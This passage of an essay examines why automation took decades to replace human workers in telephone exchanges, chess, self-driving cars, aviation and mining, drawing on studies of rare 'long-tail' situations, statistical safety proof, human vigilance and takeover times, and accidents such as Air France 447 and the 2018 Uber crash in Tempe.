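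AT&T, which dominated the US telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, asked why this took so long. AT&T had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, and operators were more than half of its workforce. It also had an urgent reason to automate, because it feared it would run out of suitable operators in the cities. The number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers, so a network of 45,000 subscribers has about a billion.

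Part of the delay was technical. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The company did not recommend automatic switching for large cities until 1917, when its engineers expected it to cut the need for operators by 70% to 80%.

Feigenbaum and Gross put more weight on how many other parts of the business depended on the operator. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets, helped confused callers and handled emergencies. Callers also asked for an exchange by name, which they could not do with a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T put letters on the dial. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, teach customers to dial, and get regulators' approval to change its prices.

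In their economic model, automating a single task can raise running costs. Suppose an activity such as billing, together with the switching it relies on, costs $1.00 per call before any savings. Automating either task saves 15 cents, and using the same method for both, manual or automatic, saves 20 cents. With both tasks manual, the cost is 80 cents. If the company automates only switching, it saves 15 cents but loses the 20 cents from matching methods, so the cost rises to 85 cents. Automating both lowers it to 50 cents, not counting the price of the machines. In general, automating switching alone raises running costs whenever matching methods saves more than automating one task.

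This explains the first 30 years better than the next 60. By 1930, 32% of AT&T's telephones had dial service, and by 1940, 60% did. Using more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's records, Feigenbaum and Gross identified 688 cities that had begun converting to dial by April 1940, then matched them to census data. Of the 50 largest cities in their census sample, 98% had at least partly converted by 1940, compared with 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of smaller ones. A manual exchange with few subscribers was simple to run, so a machine saved little there until equipment improved or the town grew.

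Size was only part of the explanation. Some independent telephone companies bought Strowger's machines early for small rural exchanges because those exchanges were hard to staff at night. AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly doesn't clearly explain its slowness either, since regulators let it raise prices to pay for new equipment, which gave it a reason to invest. The state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia were just as slow. Britain's took from 1912 to 1976 to automate, and Australia's took from 1912 to 1991.

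Telephone companies still employed operators after they replaced manual exchanges. In smaller cities, conversion cut the number of operators by nearly 50%, less than AT&T's engineers had forecast for large cities, because people still handled long-distance calls and enquiries. The Census Bureau counted 190,000 operators nationwide in 1920 and 420,000 in 1970, when machines connected nearly all local calls. Some of these operators probably worked at companies' private switchboards.

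The change was still hard on the operators it displaced. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a companion study by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that ten years later these operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Young women who entered the labour market after the change were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew.

### People who helped chess computers

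In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. For some years afterwards, many players believed that a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. They tested this in "freestyle" tournaments, which allowed any computer help. Two amateurs with three computers won one in June 2005, beating teams that included strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Their opponents also had computers, so the result is better evidence of how to use a computer than of whether a person adds anything to one.

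The computer scientist Ken Regan made a more direct comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He took 850 performances from the eight main freestyle tournaments, held between 2005 and 2008, and a similar number by computers playing alone in those years. He checked the moves with Stockfish 4, a program released in 2013. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the computers alone. People may have helped, but the evidence is less clear than the popular account suggests.

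By 2017, human-computer teams had probably lost their advantage over computers playing alone. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread about a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, includes a table from late in the tournament. Zor, apparently a computer playing alone, led with 7.5 points from 12 games, and a human-computer team was second with 7. A half-point lead could easily be luck, and the person who posted the table warned that its labels for the entrants might be wrong. Still, if human help had made much difference, the teams should have been well ahead.

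In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced AlphaZero, a program that started from random play with no human chess knowledge beyond the rules. It reached a superhuman standard within 24 hours and then defeated a world-champion program. The experiment did not test whether a person could have improved AlphaZero's moves during a game.

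### Why these jobs were easier to finish

**The consequences of an error.** A wrong number wastes a minute, and a bad chess move loses a game. A lift can kill people, but simple devices could prevent some of the worst accidents. One design from 1895 would not move the car unless all the landing doors were closed. Unlike an airliner in flight, a lift that breaks down can usually stop and hold its passengers until an engineer arrives.

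Automation finished some jobs where the surroundings are tightly controlled. A lift moves in a closed shaft, a telephone exchange handles electrical signals inside a building, and a chess program needs only the position and the rules. New metro lines have nearly as much control over their surroundings, but main-line railways do not.

Competition can encourage companies to automate a job fully, but it is not enough on its own. Chess players could see from the results whether a human partner still helped, and had good reason to drop one who didn't. A building owner who removed the attendants kept the savings. AT&T, however, automated its exchanges with little competition. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed the automation, because each company would have had fewer customers to spread the cost across. Airlines compete fiercely and still carry two pilots.

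**New equipment.** The need for new equipment is probably one reason automation took far longer in lifts and telephones than in chess. A chess player could switch to a better program almost immediately. Building owners had to replace or convert their lifts, and AT&T had to convert its exchanges town by town, much as operators of old metros have to convert them line by line.

### How often automation finishes a job

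These three examples were chosen because automation removed everyone, so they cannot show how often that happens. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) checked more systematically by looking at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but usually because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Lift attendants were the only occupation whose disappearance he attributed largely to automation.

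One in 271 over 60 years is a very low rate, but it leaves out jobs that disappeared within a broader occupation. The census counted aircraft pilots and navigators together, for example, so the loss of navigators did not count as the end of an occupation. The automation of local telephone calls did not count either, because operators still did other work.

An occupation can also survive because demand grows. Bessen notes that machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers rose. If each yard needs only 2% as much labour, a 50-fold increase in output keeps employment the same. So a large workforce does not show that automation has stalled.

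Bessen also examined a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had judged 37 occupations fully automatable with the technology of the time. None had been fully automated three years later, when Bessen wrote. Three years is too short to prove the judgement wrong, given how long lifts and telephones took to automate. Bessen's figures also end in 2010, before modern AI, and he accepted that future systems might automate whole jobs.

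The length of a delay also depends on which machine counts as the first to work. For lifts, the delay is 70 to 80 years if counted from the push-button models of about 1900, but 20 to 30 years if counted from 1950, when a lift could first do the whole job in a busy office building.

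## How much of the delay do rare situations explain?

A machine meets far more unexpected situations on a city street than in a lift shaft, a telephone exchange or a game of chess. Engineers often give this as the main reason why self-driving cars took so long. They use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

### The long-tail argument

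Driving software learns to handle common situations quickly because its training data contain thousands of examples of each. Rare situations are too numerous for engineers to list, and many never appear in the data. A car that copes with ordinary traffic will do most of its harm in these rare situations, so it can drive almost every mile well and still be too dangerous to operate without human supervision.

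*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) estimates how rare the difficult situations are. The researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for scenes such as awkward roadworks, encounters with cyclists, and animals or furniture in the road. Software selected 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,000.

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would drive about four such miles. Waymo's fleet, which was driving four million miles a week in February 2026, would drive about 1,200 a week. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer quoted in *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, said the company encounters situations every week or month that a driver might experience once in a lifetime.

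Many rare situations are combinations of familiar things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman compared two people, each with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is probably a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross and drive on. If the pole is loose, the person is probably a road worker, and the car must wait until they turn the sign round to "slow". Training data include plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but may not include this combination.

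Twenty yes-or-no facts about a scene, such as whether it is raining or whether a child is nearby, can also combine in more than a million ways. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* concludes from this that fixing one rare problem does nothing for the others, and that repeated fixes never bring failures close to zero. That is true if engineers have to fix every problem separately, but one lesson may cover many problems. A car that slows down for anything unfamiliar might cope with a loose sofa and an escaped cow without training on either.

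### Why progress can look stalled

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used a hypothetical example to show why the number of kinds of surprise matters. Suppose two cars each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. Car A faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Car B faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

After a billion miles of testing, car A's engineers have seen every kind of failure about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. Car B's engineers have seen only 1% of the kinds, and fixing all of those would raise the average distance between failures from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Both teams will have recorded about 1,000 failures, so the total doesn't distinguish the two cars, but a company can get some idea of which one its own car resembles by checking whether the same kinds of failure repeat.

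A few months earlier, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman had warned that a company might never make its cars acceptably safe if it only drives them and fixes the failures it finds.

A simple model covers the range between the two cars. Suppose that once a fleet has driven M million miles, it meets new situations at a rate of

k × M^(−a) per million miles

where k is the rate after the first million miles, and the exponent a sets how quickly new situations run out. Say the fleet meets something new every 10,000 miles at first, so k is 100, and the company will remove the drivers once that happens only every million miles. It needs a hundredfold cut.

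| Exponent a | Fall in the rate when total mileage doubles | Total miles needed for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 29% | 10 billion |
| 0.25 | 16% | 100 trillion |

Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so at an exponent of 0.25 the company would need more than 30 years of the whole country's driving. Even if its engineers fixed everything they found, outsiders would see hardly any change from one year to the next. At an exponent of 1, the company would finish after 100 million miles, about half of what Waymo's cars now drive in a year.

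These exponents are only illustrations. The model also assumes that engineers solve each situation after it occurs once and that the roads stay the same. A company that moves into a new city will meet new situations, so its progress could look worse than it is.

Karpathy described the same problem when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that reliability is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. His rule of thumb is that each added nine, a tenfold cut in failures, takes about the same amount of work. But the visible improvement shrinks with each nine. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures in every hundred attempts, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine in every ten thousand.

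Karpathy's team gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, a car that fails once per 100 miles would need six more nines, or 10 to 15 years, to reach one failure per 100 million miles. This estimate relies on Karpathy's recollection of one company, and he was unsure of the number of nines. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, later ones could take less time, because a company can hire more engineers or collect data faster.

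In the power-law model, each added nine of reliability takes ten times as many total miles as the last if the exponent is 1, and 100 times as many if it is 0.5, so a fleet would gain nines at a steady pace only if its total mileage grew exponentially. If that mileage doubled every year, the fleet would gain a nine about every 3.3 years at an exponent of 1, and about every 6.6 years at 0.5.

### How reliable are human drivers?

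A reliability percentage means little unless we know what it counts. Russell Ong, a product manager at a company that labels data on rare situations, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be comfortable with a requirement of 99.9%, but that carmakers had learned it was closer to 99.997%. If that were the share of miles driven without a serious error, the car would make one about every 33,000 miles, which is far too often. Errors would be much more frequent if it were the share of individual steering decisions.

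In her 2022 essay *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance tried to quantify human performance. She asked why AI had advanced so quickly in language and images while self-driving cars seemed stuck. She argued that researchers usually measure a model's average performance, but a car has to match people in the worst cases.

Her example of an average-case test was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the best models are right about 99.9% of the time. The test has 10,000 images, so such a model makes about ten mistakes, and a few of the images are ambiguous. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that is right 99.99% of the time from one that is right 99.999999% of the time.

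American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Vance calculated that if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. The most reliable text-generation models she cited failed about once in 33,000 attempts, roughly 300,000 times as often.

Vance called these estimates rough, and readers found several weaknesses. Drivers can correct most of their mistakes before anyone gets hurt, so few of the 100 decisions per mile are life-or-death. If drivers make only one such decision every ten miles, the human error rate is one in 10 million, or seven nines instead of ten. Road and vehicle engineers also helped lower the death rate, and their work protects people in driverless cars too. Misreading a digit is hardly comparable to a fatal crash, since a driver who can't make sense of something ahead can slow down.

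Her main point holds despite these objections. Even at seven nines, a test with 10,000 examples provides almost no evidence of whether a car is safe enough. But Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, so human-level reliability was achievable, at least within a limited operating domain.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

If fatal errors are that rare, a company has to drive a very long way to show that its car makes fewer of them. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far.

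Suppose a car has r fatal failures per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, a company needs enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 1 − C. This gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher (−ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile). A car exactly as deadly as the average driver would have a 5% chance of getting that far without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

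Kalra and Paddock also asked harder questions, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
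| The rate is 20% better than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, a car with half the human injury rate would need about 16 million miles instead of 161 million. This is why Waymo can already report statistically significant reductions in injury crashes.

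Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 fall just short of the minimum needed to assess deaths, even for a car with a perfect record. The company's main comparison also counts deaths together with serious injuries. At its spring 2026 pace of about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would take 55 years to drive 11 billion miles, and a fleet five times as large would take 11 years. By then the company would have changed its software many times, so the early miles might not be good evidence of the latest version's safety. The human death rate also changes, and fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

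Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. Waymo nevertheless opened its driverless service to the public more than five years before it had driven close to 275 million miles. In a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher objected that the calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. Developers already have evidence from design reviews, simulations and track tests before a car reaches the road, and the miles add to it. The researcher still found the calculation useful for exposing overconfident claims.

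So the difficulty of statistical proof probably explains little of the delay by itself, but it does explain why companies and regulators had to use judgement when they decided to remove the driver, and why they can reasonably disagree.

### Ways round the tail

Companies can let a machine work alone without training it on every rare situation. The oldest way is to choose a smaller operating domain. Mines keep the public out, metros put doors between passengers and the track, and Waymo chooses its streets. But a city service can't remove every rare situation this way, because some, such as a sofa falling off a lorry, can happen in any district.

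A machine can also stop when it meets something unfamiliar, as haul trucks do when they meet a fallen rock. This works as long as stopping is safe and few machines do it at once. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars, according to Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* A power cut is rare for any one street, but it affects every car in the area at once.

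Stopping is often the first step towards getting remote help. Koopman considers remote assistants essential to safety at present, and treats the industry's reliance on them as an admission that it cannot train for the whole tail. In Koopman's account, the method depends on four conditions:

- The car has to know when to ask, which is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
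- The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A person lying in the road may have tripped, or the car may have hit them.
- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
- The assistant has to avoid mistakes that the car cannot catch, such as misjudging the colour of a traffic light.

Surges in calls make the third condition harder to meet. If 700 cars called Waymo's roughly 70 assistants at once and each call took three minutes, the last car would wait nearly half an hour.

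Engineers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them. Waymo (2026) introduced a system in February that generates artificial camera and laser-sensor data for scenes its fleet has never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road users in it, or replay a real drive with the car driving differently.

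*OpenLongTail* (2026) generates artificial footage of rare events and uses it to train driving models. DNV's *why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied ai* recommends concentrating tests near the edge of safe operation, for example on the following distances and speeds at which sudden braking by the car in front would cause a crash. Most random tests would cover cases where nothing happens.

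Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Systems like Waymo's weaken that objection because they can produce details that no engineer specified. But someone still has to decide which scenes to generate, and a simulated elephant is useful only if it behaves enough like a real one. Koopman now expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations, but probably not enough to solve the problem.

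The most ambitious approach is to build models that can work out what to do in a situation they have never seen. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, using 1,000 unusual scenes, such as accidents, road closures and bad weather, recorded over two years. They compared ordinary driving models with models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path.

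The best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, scored 5.06 on the researchers' scale, compared with 3.52 for the best model without reasoning. But another reasoning model scored below two of the three models without reasoning. Most of the average scores were between 3 and 5, a range that corresponds to faults such as ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

The models also often failed to do what they had just written. A model might write that the lane ahead was closed and that it should slow down and steer left, then continue straight at the same speed. Alpamayo 2 carried out all of its stated actions in only 14% of scenes, and no model did so in much more than half. When a model's driving differed from its stated action, the stated action was usually better. This is encouraging in one respect, because the models seem to contain more useful knowledge about rare events than their driving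 shows. Wagner and colleagues did not test the software in Waymo's or Tesla's cars, so the scores don't measure how well commercial systems handle such scenes.

### How well the argument fits each machine

Rare situations explain more of the delay for self-driving cars than for any of the other machines, but not all of it. For decades cars also had trouble with ordinary perception, such as telling a pedestrian from a post. Patel suggested to Karpathy that basic perception work took up much of the time, and Wagner and colleagues describe perception as the former bottleneck. Since 2020, the number of cars, their cost and the demand for rides have also limited Waymo. Rare situations probably explain most of the gap between Karpathy's faultless ride in about 2014 and the opening of the Phoenix service in 2020, and part of the slow expansion since then.

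Rare situations also help explain why private cars remain at Level 2, since a car that has to drive anywhere meets many more of them than a taxi that operates only in certain areas and conditions.

Driverless haul trucks face fewer rare situations because mining companies control the site. Komatsu's early delay came largely from missing fleet-management software, and small mines now struggle mainly with fixed costs.

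Rare situations don't explain the delay well for metros. Unattended trains have carried passengers since 1981, so engineers have known for more than 40 years how to handle the rare events on a closed line. A planner can list those events and buy equipment for each. London keeps its drivers largely because of the cost of that equipment.

In aviation, the rare situations that matter are mostly emergencies, since automation already handles a normal cruise. Many, such as an engine fire or a pilot's collapse, are rare but foreseen. Replacing the second pilot is still difficult because the replacement must almost never fail in an emergency.

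Vance offers a rough estimate of the standard. Before the pandemic, there were about 40 million commercial flights a year and only a handful of fatal crashes. If pilots have 100 chances to crash on each flight, they crash about once in a billion chances.

Regulators also have to judge a new aircraft before it has a safety record. According to a message Les quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the FAA can see in hindsight that most large airliners had few accidents, but it has to decide at certification whether a new type will be an exception. Regulators would face the same problem with an airliner designed for one pilot.

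Some failures don't involve rare situations. Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses, which Tech Brew noted are relatively common. Koopman would still call this an edge case, because he uses the term for anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. By that definition, any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is an edge case. The definition may help engineers decide what data to collect, but it makes the long-tail explanation impossible to disprove. Koopman also cites a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. Waymo knew about the problem and had examples of it, so its difficulty was in changing what the software had learned.

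## Why does a person stay once the machine does most of the work?

Engineers often deal with rare situations by leaving them to a person. This works only if the person is ready when the machine needs help, and people who mostly watch a machine often aren't. The employer also keeps paying someone whose work the machine has largely taken over. Both problems depend on how soon the machine needs help. A machine that needs it within a second or two occupies one person all the time, but many machines can share one person if they can safely stop and wait.

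### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the best-known account of why people make a poor backup. Most of her examples came from process plants, where operators run a continuous industrial process from a control room, and some came from aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which are likely to be the hardest.

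They also lose the practice they need for those tasks. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. But when the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual.

Operators who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of what it is doing and will do next. Bainbridge noted that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who suddenly has to take over from the automation must act without it. The automation may even have hidden the problem. If a tank is leaking, for example, an automatic controller may keep opening the inlet valve to hold the level steady, and the operator may see nothing unusual until the valve is fully open.

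Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on skills that their operators had learned by running plants by hand and that the next generation would not have. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a simulated display for two hours and report occasional signals. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Later experiments found that at least half of the decline usually comes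 in the first 15 minutes.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work when she wrote that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Her claim is stronger than his results, since the 10% decline he found still leaves most signals detected. People also miss many signals from the start, which is at least as worrying as the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which people initially detected only about 67% to 85% of signals. Two of the three groups ended only slightly above 50%. These people saw about 30 signals an hour, whereas a person supervising good automation may wait months for a serious failure, and detection generally gets worse as signals become rarer.

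In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or a telephone call restored performance, and so did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about why performance declines. People may become worse at distinguishing signals, become more reluctant to report them, or stop looking. Breaks are probably an employer's most dependable remedy, but someone else has to watch the machine during them.

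Driving experiments have found a similar decline. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful.

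### How long drivers take to resume control

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on how long drivers take to resume control after the car signals them to. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over the driving at 70 miles per hour when nothing was urgent, as Claims Journal (2017) reported. The fastest took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who see no danger have little reason to hurry, so the slowest times don't show how people would respond in an emergency.

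Drivers also need time to steer well after they take back the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed how 37 experienced drivers steered in a simulator after the automation switched off. The drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle into steady steering. The table converts these times into distance travelled at 70 miles per hour.

| What the researchers measured | Time | Distance |
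|---|---|---|
| Average time to resume control, 520 cases | 2.72 seconds | 85 metres |
| Fastest driver when nothing was urgent | 1.9 seconds | 60 metres |
| Slowest driver when nothing was urgent | 25.7 seconds | 800 metres |
| Time until steering was steady | 35–40 seconds | 1.1–1.3 km |

Designers can help drivers by warning them earlier, but only up to a point. Liang and colleagues concluded that drivers take over better when they have some time to spare, but worse when the warning comes much too early. They may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

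Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied cars with Level 2 systems on real roads. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They calculated how soon the two would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest such time was lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before.

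The drivers did not necessarily make things worse. Many probably intervened because the gap was already shrinking, and nobody knows what the system would have done if they hadn't. But the danger often kept growing after the person took control. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

Even a driver who is watching the road may respond too late. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used highly reliable but imperfect automation. At the end of a drive, some drivers came upon a stationary car or a large bag in their lane. Although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it. Apparently they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where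 drivers are looking would not have detected the problem.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The same fault disabled the protection that normally keeps an Airbus from stalling, or losing lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

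The aircraft was still flying normally. If the pilots had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly where they were, they could have waited for the probes to recover, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. To recover, he needed to lower the nose, but he mostly kept pulling back while the stall warning sounded. The captain returned after about a minute and a half but could not work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

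The accident fits Bainbridge's account closely. The automation handed over control without warning, at night, because of a fault the pilots did not understand. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem.

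The accident is evidence that a person's presence in the cockpit doesn't guarantee a competent backup, but a single accident is weak evidence of how often human backup fails. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, and second pilots have repeatedly saved flights after a colleague collapsed. Removing the pilots would not have saved this aircraft either, because its autopilot had stopped flying it.

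### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, the main job of the woman in the driver's seat of an Uber test car was to watch the road and the automation. The car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour at night in Tempe, Arizona, when a pedestrian began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

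| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead, but never classified her correctly |
| About 6 to 1 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The pedestrian died. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked down for nearly a third of that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to avoid the crash. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed an average of 2.72 seconds, even with an alert from the car, so some attentive people would also have had little time to spare.

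The operator had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB described her distraction as typical of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Over about ten months before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although supervisors rarely checked the camera recordings.

Because Uber relied on a human backup, it felt able to remove other safeguards. Its software did not brake hard if braking could only soften a collision, partly because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to prevent radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

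About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one to run more cars. The second operator had mainly recorded unusual events, but could also have noticed the pedestrian or the phone. Even then, the Tempe centre employed 254 operators for 40 cars, or more than six per car across all shifts. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again and added a camera system that immediately alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

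### Why some developers skipped the handover

At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when the car signals. Google considered a similar arrangement in the early 2010s, when it let employees use a motorway driving system on their commutes. The employees had promised to watch the road, but cameras recorded them using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping at motorway speed. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the company had abandoned the approach because drivers lost track of what was happening around them.

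*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) describes an argument that safety has an "uncanny valley", in which systems that do nearly all the driving but rely on a person to monitor them are more dangerous than either simpler or fully automated ones. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is still driving. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two studies that recommended stopping the car automatically in some situations without asking the driver to take over.

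Carmakers also have an engineering reason to skip Level 3. If some drivers need 20 seconds to respond, the car has to remain safe for 20 seconds in a situation it can't fully handle. A car that can do this may be close to being able to stop safely by itself, which would make it Level 4 in the same conditions. This depends on the road, since stopping is much easier in a slow traffic jam than on a fast motorway with no shoulder. The first Level 3 cars on sale worked only at low speeds.

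But skipping the stage was risky for the business. Ford said in 2016 that it would go straight to driverless cars by 2021. When its partner Argo AI closed in 2022, Ford shifted its spending to Level 2 and Level 3 systems. A carmaker can sell a driver-assistance system long before it can remove the driver, whereas a Level 4 developer may earn almost nothing for a decade. Companies that skip Level 3 as a product still need people to watch their test cars, as Uber did in Tempe.

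### When automating 99% of the work saves no one

A company with 100 machines and 100 attendants may save no labour by automating 99% of the work. The remaining 1% adds up to one full-time job, but if any machine might need immediate help at any moment, all 100 attendants have to stay. Airlines keep their pilots for a similar reason.

Savings begin when one person can look after several machines. If each supervisor has N machines, the share of labour saved, compared with one attendant per machine, is

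1 − 1/N

| Machines per supervisor (N) | Supervisors for 100 machines | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 50 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 80% |
| 20 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |

Most of the labour saving comes from the first few machines added per supervisor. Going from one machine per supervisor to five saves 80% of the labour, while going from 20 to 100 saves only another 4 percentage points. In mining, going from Rio Tinto's 25 trucks per controller to the 100 that CiDi claims would save three more percentage points. Very high ratios therefore matter less than they sound, although they still matter to a company with thousands of machines.

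The formula assumes that a supervisor costs the same as an attendant and that automation creates no other jobs. If a supervisor costs 50% more, and every ten machines need one extra technician paid an attendant's wage, having one supervisor for every 20 machines saves 82.5% of the wage bill instead of 95%.

### What limits the number of machines per person

The ratio depends on how often the machines need help and how long each request takes. If each machine asks for help λ times an hour, and each request takes s hours, N machines create Nλs hours of work every hour. One person can do at most one hour of it, so

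N ≤ 1/(λs)

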